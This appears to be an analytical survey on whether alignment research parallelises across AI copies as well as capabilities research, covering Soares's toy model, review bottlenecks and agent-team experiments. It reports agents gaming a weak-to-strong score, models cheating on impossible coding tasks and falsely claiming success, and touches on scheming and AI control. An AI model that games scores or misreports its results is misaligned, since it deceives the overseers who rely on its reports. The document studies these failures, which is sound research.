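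Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the time lags of three ways AI could speed up its own development. Improving software has the shortest lag, which is the time it takes to train a new model. Expanding chip production has the longest because it requires building new factories.

Other waits depend on people and the physical world. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. They also give an example of a delay set by law. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, a notice period that faster thinking would not shorten. The meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

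An AI laboratory has similar waits when people must approve a large training run, or when it releases a model to a few users and watches for problems before releasing it more widely. A laboratory in a hurry can skip these steps, unlike the computation in a training run.

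## Whether alignment research divides into independent tasks less readily than capabilities research

Alignment and capabilities research both contain steps that have to wait for earlier results. If alignment research has the longer chain of such steps, extra AI copies will speed it up less than capabilities research. Some alignment researchers have argued since 2013 that its chain is longer. Nobody has measured the chains in either field, so the case rests on arguments, a toy model and comparisons with the history of science.

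### Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, gave an early argument that alignment research is harder to divide than capabilities research in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He expected FAI, or "friendly AI", to require a mathematical theory of how an AI system could improve itself without changing its goals. Such a theory develops through insights that build on one another, whereas developers who ignore safety can assemble a system from many pieces that different people make at the same time. Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth would probably help, because it would leave more years to develop the theory.

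Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put numbers on the argument in 2022. The first premise is that alignment takes two kinds of work. In Soares's toy model it takes 1,000 person-years in total:

- 900 person-years come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them all in five years.
- The other 100 person-years come in four pieces of 25 years each, and no number of people can finish any of these pieces sooner.

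The second premise is that alignment research must be finished before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities. If AGI is 26 years away, there is time for the long pieces, which need 25 years. Now suppose that a project would complete all 900 person-years of divisible work but also bring AGI two years closer. In the model, the long pieces would then not be finished in time, because only 24 years would remain.

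The third premise is that additional researchers will arrive too late. Many people expect researchers to move into alignment once advanced AI exists and they can study it directly. Soares expects only a few calendar years to remain by then, which would be enough for the newcomers to finish the work they can divide among themselves, but not the tasks that take longer.

The model also implies that adding researchers beyond 40 saves no time. Forty could finish everything in 25 years, with four taking one long piece each and the other 36 doing five short pieces each. Up to that size, doubling the staff halves the time.

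Soares's conclusion also depends on how long the chain is in capabilities research, which the toy model leaves out by taking the arrival date of AGI as given. If that chain is equally long, extra researchers will not bring the date much closer either. Yudkowsky personally estimated odds of between 2:1 and 4:1, or a probability of 67% to 80%, that friendly AI involves problems that need deep insight and are harder to divide than the work on other designs.

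Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was much more doubtful in the discussion below Yudkowsky's post. He split the argument into five claims, saw no case for giving any of them more than even odds, and put the probability that all five are true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky objected that almost anything looks improbable if you split it into enough separate claims.

Only two of the five claims concern how alignment research divides. One is that a good outcome depends mainly on having the right theory, and the other is that the theory is difficult mainly because its steps come in sequence. If the two were independent, Christiano's ceiling would imply at most a 25% chance that both are true. Christiano also pointed out that the important problems might get solved in many other ways, some of which benefit from having more people at work at once.

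### Einstein, Grothendieck and slow insights

Soares supports the first premise with two examples, Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Soares finds it hard to imagine either happening without someone withdrawing for years to rework the basic concepts.

The examples do show that some advances take one mind a long time. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first idea, in 1907, to the final equations of general relativity. But the examples also show that much of the surrounding work can happen in parallel. Einstein used geometry that mathematicians had worked out in the previous century for other reasons. Grothendieck had many collaborators, who could develop different parts of his theory once its basic concepts were in place.

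Two famous cases also can't show how often a field depends on such an insight. Critics of Soares noted that all the examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering has sped up greatly in wartime, when governments assigned far more people to it. Defenders answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. In their view, large numbers of engineers will be useful only after somebody finds the right framework.

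More importantly for AI copies, Soares counts in human years. Most of Einstein's eight years went into thinking, and a copy that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would get through eight years of thought in about three months, and one of Soares's 25-year pieces in ten months. So the argument is strong against a plan that relies on more copies, but much weaker against one that relies on faster copies.

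In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a 2013 reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace argued that if the economy grows but the population doesn't, research should become less parallel, which would favour fields that are hard to divide. Each person would get more done in a lifetime, so one person could do in sequence the work that several would have shared, and would remember all of it. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that uses its chips to run each AI copy faster rather than run more copies.

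Soares also expects slow progress because technical fields often build up around slightly wrong concepts, and it may take a new generation of researchers to replace those concepts. Faster thinking might not remove this delay. If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares doubts that five years will be enough, however many people join. A laboratory can start new copies of an AI in seconds, but they learned from the same literature as the old copies and may have picked up the same wrong concepts. Producing a new generation may require training a new model.

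### Many separate attempts

Soares also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In Soares's experience, each new person who can lead alignment research follows their own intuition in a new direction, and assistants can make that person perhaps twice as fast. If every direction took 30 years to succeed, ten leaders would need as long as one.

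Other researchers replied that a young field should work this way. When nobody knows which method will succeed, separate attempts cover more possibilities, and people can join the best ones later. They also noted that few kinds of work go four times as fast with four times as many people, so alignment may be no exception.

How much separate attempts help depends on how much they differ. Soares's example is the worst case, because every direction takes equally long. Suppose instead that each direction takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. The average is still 30 years, but with N independent attempts, the first success comes on average after:

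10 + 40/(N + 1) years

The time needed is 30 years with one attempt, 18 with four, 14 with nine and 10.4 with 99. Extra attempts save a lot of time at first, but they cannot reduce the time needed below 10 years, the length of the shortest path.

Directions may also differ in value. Suppose the chance that a direction is worth more than x falls in proportion to x^−α, so that a few directions are worth far more than the rest. For α above 1, the expected value of the best of N directions grows as N^(1/α). At α = 2, λ is 0.5 and the best of 1,000 directions is worth about 32 times as much as a single direction. At α = 1.1, it is worth more than 500 times as much. One person who replied to Soares simulated a distribution of this kind and found that the best result grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

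Unlike Soares's human leaders, copies of one model share their intuitions, so many of them could work on the same path and divide up whatever parts are divisible. But a thousand copies may choose the same few paths, which would lose much of the benefit of separate attempts. And a laboratory gains from having the best of a thousand directions only if it can tell which one is best.

### Chains in capabilities research

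Capabilities research also has long series of steps that must be done in order. Suppose AGI requires eight large training runs in a row, each planned using the results of the one before, and each run takes three months. The runs would take two years, regardless of how many copies work on them or how fast the copies think. Speeding up only the divisible part of capabilities research would then not bring AGI closer, and the trade in Soares's model would no longer lose two years.

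With fast enough copies, the field that has the longer chain for people could have the shorter one for AI systems. To use invented numbers, copies working at 30 times human speed would finish a 25-year chain of pure thought in ten months, while the eight training runs would still take two years. The reversal also depends on copies that can do original conceptual work, and on conclusions that don't have to wait months for people to check them.

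Some critics of Soares doubt that alignment research can get far ahead of capabilities research. They compare it to nuclear fusion safety, which engineers can hardly work out before they know what kind of reactor they will have. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives this view some support. As models became more capable, researchers could test ideas about deception and oversight that had been purely theoretical. If most alignment work is like this, extra years of work before the right models exist are worth less than Soares assumes.

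However, work that depends on current models has to wait for each new one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how an automated alignment programme might run. Copies of the current AI agent work with people to find a way to align the next agent. They then estimate the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys the new agent, which then helps align its own successor.

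This plan adds a safety assessment to every generation of models. If training takes three months and the assessment takes two, a laboratory that waits for the assessment needs five months per generation instead of three. More copies could shorten the assessment by doing whatever work can be divided among them. The remaining time delays capabilities research too, provided the laboratory waits.

### The research areas one by one

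Alignment research and capabilities research each cover very different kinds of work, so it helps to look at particular areas. Soares calls the study of how models think and behave the clearest case of parallel work, because many people could make observations at the same time. The clearest case of serial work is the theory of minds and goals, often called agent foundations. Soares places much of today's alignment research in between, and considers it more parallel the closer it comes to observing current models.

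More recent writing on which alignment problems to hand over to AI systems makes nearly the same division. It classifies much empirical work, including AI control (finding ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned), as parallel because one project rarely has to wait for another. It classifies most theoretical work as serial because a central problem blocks everything else, and nobody understands that problem well enough to split it into parts.

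The table extends these judgements to other areas. The last column shows whether a published argument or this comparison's own inference supports each placement.

| Area | What copies can do at the same time | What has to wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour studies | Thousands of separate tests | General explanations wait for the test results | Soares for the parallel part, inference for the wait |
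| Evaluations | Build separate tests | Harder tests wait for models that pass the old ones | Later writing for the parallel part, inference for the wait |
| Interpretability | Study different parts of a model | Most studies wait for a reliable method | Inference |
| Oversight methods | Try variants of a method | A full solution waits for a way to combine related evidence | Inference from Bowkis and colleagues |
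| Agent foundations | Try a few rival approaches | Nearly everything waits for the right concepts | Soares and later writing |
| Architecture search | Try many designs on small models | Large-scale tests wait for the small ones | Inference |
| Data and training environments | Build separate datasets and environments | Proof that they help waits for a training run | Inference |
| Efficiency engineering | Speed up different operations | The next target waits for a new measurement of what is slowest | Inference |
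| Large training runs | A few runs, as chips allow | Each run waits for lessons from earlier ones | Inference |

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is hard to classify as parallel or serial work. A model has a huge number of internal parts, which AI copies could examine separately. But if the method for reading those parts is wrong, all of that work may have to be redone. Finding a good method is more serial, since each proposal tends to start from the failures of earlier ones.

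Oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. AI copies can test many versions of debate at once on questions with known answers. But Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods may still fail, because they offer no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. If so, more experiments of the same kind won't be enough, and progress on the main problem may depend on a new idea.

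Architecture search and efficiency engineering look easier to divide, partly because people can break them into many short trials, but the trials affect each other. A change that speeds up one operation may lose almost all its value once a colleague removes that operation. Two designs that each improve a small model may cancel each other out when combined. The laboratory therefore has to stop periodically to merge the changes and measure again.

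Building evaluations for safety and building training environments for capabilities are almost the same kind of work. In both, copies write realistic tasks and a way to score them, and most tasks don't depend on the others, so there is little reason to expect λ to differ between them.

The areas of alignment research that study existing models seem to divide into independent tasks about as well as most areas of capabilities research. Agent foundations seems to divide worse than anything in capabilities research except large training runs. So the claim that alignment research divides less readily is plausible only if alignment needs a good deal of theory to succeed.

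Carlsmith expects that the full path to safe superintelligence will include important ideas that no experiment or proof can test at the time. But he is cautiously optimistic that no major advance of this kind is needed to reach a nearer goal, an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If this is right, most of the work before that point would resemble current empirical research, and AI systems, which could think faster than people, would do the work that requires long chains of theoretical reasoning.

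### Four properties that people confuse

People arguing about whether alignment research is "serial" often mix up four properties of research tasks, which have different effects on a laboratory running many AI copies.

*Dependence between tasks* is what Soares's argument is about, and it directly limits what extra copies can add.

Task length affects when AI systems become able to do the work, since they tend to master short tasks first. It has much less effect on how many copies can work at once. A thousand copies could build a thousand test environments in parallel even if each took a month, though the laboratory would wait a month for the first.

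*Ease of checking* determines how quickly a laboratory can use a result and how far it can trust it. It is different from dependence, as general relativity shows. Finding the theory took years of sequential work, but Carlsmith points out that physicists could check it with mathematics and observations. Ethics is nearly the reverse, since many philosophers can write about separate questions at the same time, but their colleagues will still disagree about most of the answers.

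*Dependence on the newest model* determines how early the work can start. A laboratory that tests whether its current model hides its abilities learns little about a successor that doesn't exist yet. The successor's tests are easy to divide among copies, which may be able to run them all at once on the day it arrives, but they can't be run before then.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast, rates five safety areas and five capabilities areas on seven factors, with higher ratings for factors that make automation easier. It concludes that most capabilities areas will speed up tenfold before safety research does. The ratings combine the author's judgement with that of several AI models, after about a week's work. The table gives the averages of the published ratings for four of the factors.

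| Factor | Safety areas | Capabilities areas |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Clear feedback on success | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little need for extra computing power | 8.1 | 4.5 |

Task length hardly differs between the fields. Safety research has much worse feedback but is much less limited by computing power, which is usually what prevents extra researchers from running more experiments. The forecast explicitly leaves out how well the work divides among many researchers, so its prediction that safety will lag is not evidence that λ_S is lower than λ_C, although people could easily read it that way.

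A field with few suitable people advances slowly even when its tasks are independent, so a shortage of talent can also look like a long chain of dependent tasks. In the 2013 discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai suggested that humanity has plenty of technical talent that could move into safety research but much less philosophical talent. Copying would end that shortage as soon as one model had the talent, but dependent tasks would still have to be done in order.

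### Unchecked results as a queue

Alignment and capabilities research seem to differ most in how people check the work, and checking can force otherwise independent tasks to be done one after another. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a measurement improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. In normal science, they interpret experiments, derive predictions and run further tests. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof is available when they have to judge the work.

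Capabilities research includes a great deal of "number-go-up" work, which tries to improve a measurable score, and some normal science. Carlsmith counts most empirical alignment research as normal science, such as an experiment in which researchers trained models to have hidden goals and then tested whether auditing techniques could find them. Other alignment research is conceptual, including formal definitions of agency, descriptions of possible threats, and overall plans for safety. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a weak record of evaluating conceptual research.

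Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about the empirical part. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust the training. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but can't safely test this by giving it the chance. The researcher has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. These may be easy to score, but the researcher must also judge how much they reveal, and that judgement isn't easy to score.

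Interpretability research has already had this problem. Many people joined the field, and some of their methods appeared to account for 40% to 60% of what a model was doing in a particular case. The details that matter for safety may appear only when a method accounts for something like 99%, so the field may have progressed less rapidly than it seemed to. Adding researchers produced more results of the same sort without settling whether the methods were good enough.

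If only a reviewer can tell which results are good, a backlog forms when copies produce results faster than the reviewer can check them. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who can keep up with 50 copies, oversees 1,000, and each copy finishes one study a week. The backlog then grows by 950 studies a week. After ten weeks it reaches 9,500, which would take the reviewer more than three and a half years to clear even if the copies stopped working. The laboratory gets 50 checked studies a week whether it runs 50 copies or a million, so λ is zero above 50 copies.

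Delays begin before the reviewer is fully busy. If studies arrive at random times and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average time from the end of a study to the end of its review:

T = 1/(μ − a)

Here μ is the number of studies the reviewer can check in a week, and a is the number that arrive. With μ at 50, the average wait for a review is about 0.3 days for 25 copies, 1.4 days for 45 and a week for 49. If ten studies each depend on the checked result of the previous one, 25 copies spend about three days in total waiting for reviews, and 49 copies spend ten weeks.

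A laboratory can shorten the queue for human review if an automatic test first removes most of the weak results. In capabilities research, a benchmark might pick the best 20 of 1,000 ideas, so people need to review only those 20. Some alignment problems allow this too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes automated researchers working on ten such problems, but warns that success on tasks with public benchmarks or automated audits may not carry over to open-ended research.

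Extra reviewers can divide separate studies among themselves, but they help less with the final decision about whether a model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues point out that somebody has to combine all the evidence and allow for weaknesses that several studies share. The number of pairs of studies that might share an assumption grows roughly with the square of the number of studies, as communication channels do with team size in Brooks's count. In practice reviewers would group similar studies and compare far fewer pairs, but a larger body of evidence can still be harder to judge.

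The laboratory could also build on results without waiting for anyone to check them. Capabilities researchers can often do this because a bad idea shows up in a failed training run and they can try again. Carlsmith notes that if the argument that a model is safe contains a mistake, researchers might not get a second try. The behavior of current models is another reason to be cautious about unchecked results. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

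But human review doesn't always have to delay the work. Carlsmith suggests that people could read the results as they come out, while the copies keep working, and intervene only when they find a problem. Any work the copies have built on a mistake by then has to be discarded, so this works best when mistakes are rare and easy to see.

Carlsmith's main hope is that the copies will first do a lot of empirical research on how to check research. For example, they could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model's help to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If such methods also work for conceptual alignment research, the number of studies a laboratory can check will grow with the number of copies, and the queue of unchecked studies may never form. But if the AI reviewers share the AI researchers'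 blind spots, the queue will get shorter because the reviewers miss more errors.

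## Experiments with teams of AI agents on safety and capabilities research

Nobody has measured λ for both safety and capabilities research with the same method, but teams of AI agents make that possible. To measure λ, an experiment has to change only the number of agents and keep the problem, the model and the time the same. Most experiments so far changed something else, such as the number of chips or the budget.

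### How to read λ from an experiment

Here is an invented example. One agent and a team of 16 start from the same program, and each has a week to improve it. If the team makes four times as much progress, then 16^λ = 4, so λ is 0.5. For a team of N agents:

λ = ln(progress of N agents / progress of one agent) / ln N

The difficulty is that the team gets further and so reaches harder problems. Suppose λ really is 0.5, β is 2, and one agent doubles A in a week. In the standard formula for research output, 16 agents would then multiply A by 3.6. That is a gain of 2.6 against the single agent's gain of 1, and the calculation above would give a λ of only 0.35. Comparing times avoids the error. The 16 agents pass the single agent's final level after a quarter of the week, so with T_1 and T_N as the times that one agent and N agents need for the same result:

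λ = ln(T_1 / T_N) / ln N = ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5

Experimenters also have to decide whether to add chips with each agent. If they do, the exponent they measure is for labour and computing power together. If they keep the number of chips fixed, the exponent is for labour alone, and it will be lower wherever agents have to wait for chips.

### Nine agents on an alignment problem

The most detailed experiment on safety research, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI system more capable than people.

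The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% using only the teacher's labels scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh as many. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones.

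Each agent had its own sandbox, a separate computing environment. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and uploaded their code to shared storage. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of letting agents read each other's findings, and copying every finding into every sandbox worked best. An agent could then browse and come across results it would not have known to search for. This comparison comes from development runs, not a full-scale test.

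Each agent also started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. A second team of nine started without directions and soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, which would be a little under 0.7. Agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether they had to follow a fixed workflow or worked from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

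The agents repeatedly tried to game the score. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some trained a model many times with different random seeds and kept the highest-scoring result. Others worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing only that prediction and checking whether the score rose. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They found and disqualified such entries, but the agents found new tricks after each fix.

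The agents developed their methods for judging which of two chat answers people prefer, and the methods carried over only partly to other tasks. On new data, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the score of the best human-tuned method on coding. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues tried only one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise, and they suspect that they set up this trial badly.

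These results can't be used to estimate λ, because the number of agents never changed. The two teams do show that nine agents can achieve quite different amounts depending on how a laboratory starts them off, but some of the difference may be chance, because there was only one team of each kind.

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of such agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but their own figures suggest a limit. If nine agents need five days, 9,000 agents would need about seven minutes at λ = 1 and almost four hours at λ = 0.5. A single training run in this experiment can take nearly two hours, so the work could not be finished in seven minutes, and even four hours would leave time for only two or three runs in sequence.

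### Teams of one to a hundred agents

The nearest thing to a measurement of λ comes mostly from capabilities research and other technical work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of up to 100 agents, giving them 12 hours on each of 12 tasks. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a small model. About half the tasks were AI research, such as speeding up operations on graphics chips, and the others came from fields such as geophysics and computer security. A program scored every attempt, and only a group's best score counted.

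The agents worked either independently or in teams that shared a forum and had no manager. The table shows their scores, out of 100, on a task to produce a computer-checked mathematical proof. The last column applies the first formula above, assuming a score of zero means no progress.

| Group | Average or expected best score | λ, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3.5 | |
| One team of 10 | 23.2 | 0.82 |
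| 100 independent agents | 19.0 | 0.37 |
| Ten separate teams of 10 | 54.8 | 0.60 |

The same hundred agents therefore have a λ of 0.37 or 0.60, depending on how the laboratory groups them. Teams helped most on this task. Averaged over all 12 tasks, separate teams of ten outperformed the same number of independent agents by 10% with 10 agents and by 27% with 100.

These values are rough because the scores have no natural unit. On one of the graphics chip tasks, a single agent made an operation 3.58 times as fast on average, and a team of ten made it 6.74 times as fast. λ is 0.35 if progress is measured as the speed added to a starting value of 1, but 0.17 if it is measured as the number of doublings in speed. Measuring the time taken to reach a fixed score would remove this ambiguity.

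On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100 agents, it scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. Agents copied each other quickly; in one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team but leaves a large one with a single approach. The drop in score fits the decline in Gunther's law, but there were only one to five runs at each team size. In the largest teams, the forum's index also listed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have changed the team size at which scores peaked.

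Another result is evidence against running fewer, faster copies. On a data classification task, single agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours used the same number of agent-hours as one agent working for twelve, and they raised the average by 5.4 points. Fitting that gain with the standard formula would require a λ above 1. More likely, this small model stopped producing useful ideas after six hours, and a second agent produced some that the first had not. If so, doubling the model's speed would have added less than a point. The comparison covers only one task, and a stronger model may keep improving for longer.

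*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested different numbers of agents on 30 machine learning contests from the website Kaggle. In the main system, the agents built on each other's programs. The table shows the average percentage of human entrants the agents beat, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
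| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight agents did at least as well in 3 hours as one agent in 24, so λ between one agent and eight is about 1 or slightly higher. But four agents and eight scored almost the same, which suggests that λ is close to zero in that range. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a smooth formula that matches the overall results closely, but for 72 hours it predicts a rise from 74 to 78 between four and eight agents that did not appear in the measured scores.

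The experiment also gave each agent its own chip, so it measures the combined effect of adding labour and computing power. The eight agents that shared nothing were faster than one agent at first, but after three days their score was almost the same as the single agent's.

### One agent with more chips, money or time

Other experiments kept a single agent or a fixed team and gave it more resources. Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch for one agent, which follows a single path as it repeatedly edits and tests a training program. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy wants a later version to imitate a research community instead of a single PhD student.

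The best-known parallel version still had one agent. SkyPilot, which makes software for running such jobs, gave it 16 chips and reported that it reached the best result of a one-chip run nine times as fast. The calculation for λ would give 0.79 here, but that is an exponent for chips, not researchers. SkyPilot says the agent also went from trying one change at a time with one chip to testing grids of 10 to 13 combinations at once with 16, and so noticed changes that work well only together.

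Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with a fixed team of agents. Going from one chip to four made each experiment 2.18 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.56. The gain was smaller because each training run took only a few minutes, and extra chips did not shorten the time the agents spent thinking.

When training runs are longer, agents spend much more time waiting than reasoning. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project in which agents studied how to improve models after their initial training. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and 3.6% reasoning, so even infinitely fast thinking would have saved only 3.6% of their time. Because the chips were already busy, extra agents sharing them would mostly have had to wait too.

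METR (2026) varied spending to compare AI agents with human researchers. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and humans would achieve the same improvement. The agent would do better with a smaller budget, and the humans with a larger one. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to cut a model's training time. It ran one agent at a time, each with 32 chips and up to $10,000 over five days. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% cut in training time.

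Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, giving horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of how much money people need for each 1% cut. If they needed only $1,000, the horizons would shrink to $120 and $160.

The study can't be used to estimate λ because it never had two agents working together. It does raise the closely related question of why running an agent twice wouldn't double the gain, even if the agent beats people on a budget of $1,000. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low apples does well at first, but a second copy finds them already taken. The same pattern appeared in RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks on which agents beat human experts at small budgets and fell behind at large ones.

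Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* varied the model and the running time across 153 runs on a related contest about training methods. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, closed 41% of the gap between the starting program and the human record in its first day, and 82% in 8.7 days. Estimating λ would also require a run with several copies working together. If nine copies closed 82% of the gap in one day, λ would be about 1, and if they took three days, it would be about 0.5. The comparison would have to allow for the single-agent run being the best of several, and for any helpers that agent started by itself.

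### What a better researcher saves

A laboratory can also speed up research by choosing experiments better, and this gain does not depend on the number of researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. The 24 human experts who attempted the tasks had the same coding agent. Each model and each expert had one chip, ran one experiment at a time and could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

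If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. For the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores, ignoring chip time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the newest models have improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at surpassing it.

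TasteVal does not measure λ, because each run had one researcher, but it does show how much the alternative to more copies may be worth. Where experiments take up nearly all the time, a multiplier of 2.3 makes research 2.3 times as fast. For the same gain, a laboratory would need 5.3 times as many researchers at λ = 0.5 and 3.3 times as many at λ = 0.7. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more chips are not a full substitute either, because they do not add rounds of learning from results.

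This gain should apply to at least some safety research, because the eight tasks include defending models against hostile prompts and modelling human preferences. However, all eight have numerical scores and give quick feedback.

### Trammell's two experiments

In Trammell's first experiment, larger and larger groups of agents work on NanoGPT for a fixed period. Experimenters could use groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents, all with the same model and starting program, and record how long each group takes to reach a series of training speeds. If λ is constant, a graph of ln T against ln N, where T is the time taken to reach a given speed and N is the number of agents, is a straight line with a slope of −λ. If the line flattens as the groups grow, they are approaching Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers.

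The speedrun suits this purpose because progress on it seems to have become harder only slowly. METR found that each 1% cut in training time took people about the same effort while that time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That would put β near zero over this range, so comparing progress in a fixed time should be nearly as good as comparing the time taken to make the same progress. METR doubts that this holds over a wider range.

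Luck is a bigger problem. A program's running time varies slightly between runs, so the best of 1,000 attempts will look faster than it is. Larger groups make more attempts and so benefit more from luck, which would make λ too high without a correction. METR reran promising programs at least 40 times each, and the apparent gains of the two oldest models it tested disappeared.

The second experiment would test whether people could have found past improvements at the same time. Experimenters would add each past change to the original program by itself. If the change helps, someone could have found it at the start, but if it helps only after an earlier change, the two had to come in order. Linking these dependent pairs gives the longest chain of changes that had to come one after another. Suppose, as an invented example, that the longest chain among 77 record-setting changes is 11. If every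 change took equally long, even an unlimited number of researchers could have finished the contest at most seven times as fast as one researcher working through all 77.

The NanoGPT history can be misleading when used with this method. METR found that the first 20 records mostly brought in techniques from elsewhere, which people could have tried at the same time. One third of the later records introduced new ideas, so λ may be lower for them. Record 12 used a software library that had just come out, so no team could have adopted it sooner. An AI system found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months but could have found at any time. The official history also leaves out failed attempts, which may have helped contestants decide what to try next.

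### A matching pair for a safety problem

Weak-to-strong supervision could serve as the safety counterpart to NanoGPT. Groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies would work on it, with the same model and number of chips per agent as in the capabilities test. To prevent cheating, the target should be a score on data the agents never see, with very few submissions allowed.

The two tasks should also have experiments of similar length, so that they can be compared fairly. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes, while a training run in the weak-to-strong study can take almost two hours. Each of the nine agents worked for 89 hours on average, which is enough time for about 45 of the longer runs in sequence or thousands of the shorter ones. If these two tasks were compared, λ_S might be lower than λ_C only because the safety runs are slower. A capabilities task with two-hour runs would remove the difference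 in run length.

A large laboratory could afford such a test. If finishing times typically vary by a factor of about 1.65 between identical runs, ten runs with one agent and ten with 16 would give λ with a standard error of about 0.08. At $22 per agent-hour and 89 hours per run, this would cost roughly $330,000 for each field. That many runs would barely be enough, because a true difference of 0.2 between the fields would be less than two standard errors. Using groups of 64 agents instead of 16 would make the difference much clearer, for about $1.3 million per field.

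For the second experiment, safety researchers may have better records than those from the speedrun, because the agents log failures as well as successes. One of the best weak-to-strong methods, which scored 0.93, finds a signal inside the strong model that separates better answers from worse ones, uses that signal to choose training examples, adjusts the model until its answers are consistent, and averages 16 trained models. Experimenters could add each of these parts separately to a simple method. Averaging would probably help almost any method, so an agent could have found it at the start, but choosing examples this way requires the signal.

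### Why scored safety problems are probably the easiest to divide

Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and notes that most alignment problems lack one. With a numerical score, agents can pursue different ideas without first agreeing on what counts as progress, and their results don't have to wait for human review. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without an automatic scorer, choosing the best team would be a separate problem.

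A λ_S estimated from weak-to-strong supervision would therefore probably be too high for alignment research as a whole. It might also be close to λ_C because in both cases agents adjust a training method and check a score. This is an inference, and no experiment has compared scored and unscored safety problems. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to evaluate less well-defined work, which might make that work easier to divide too.

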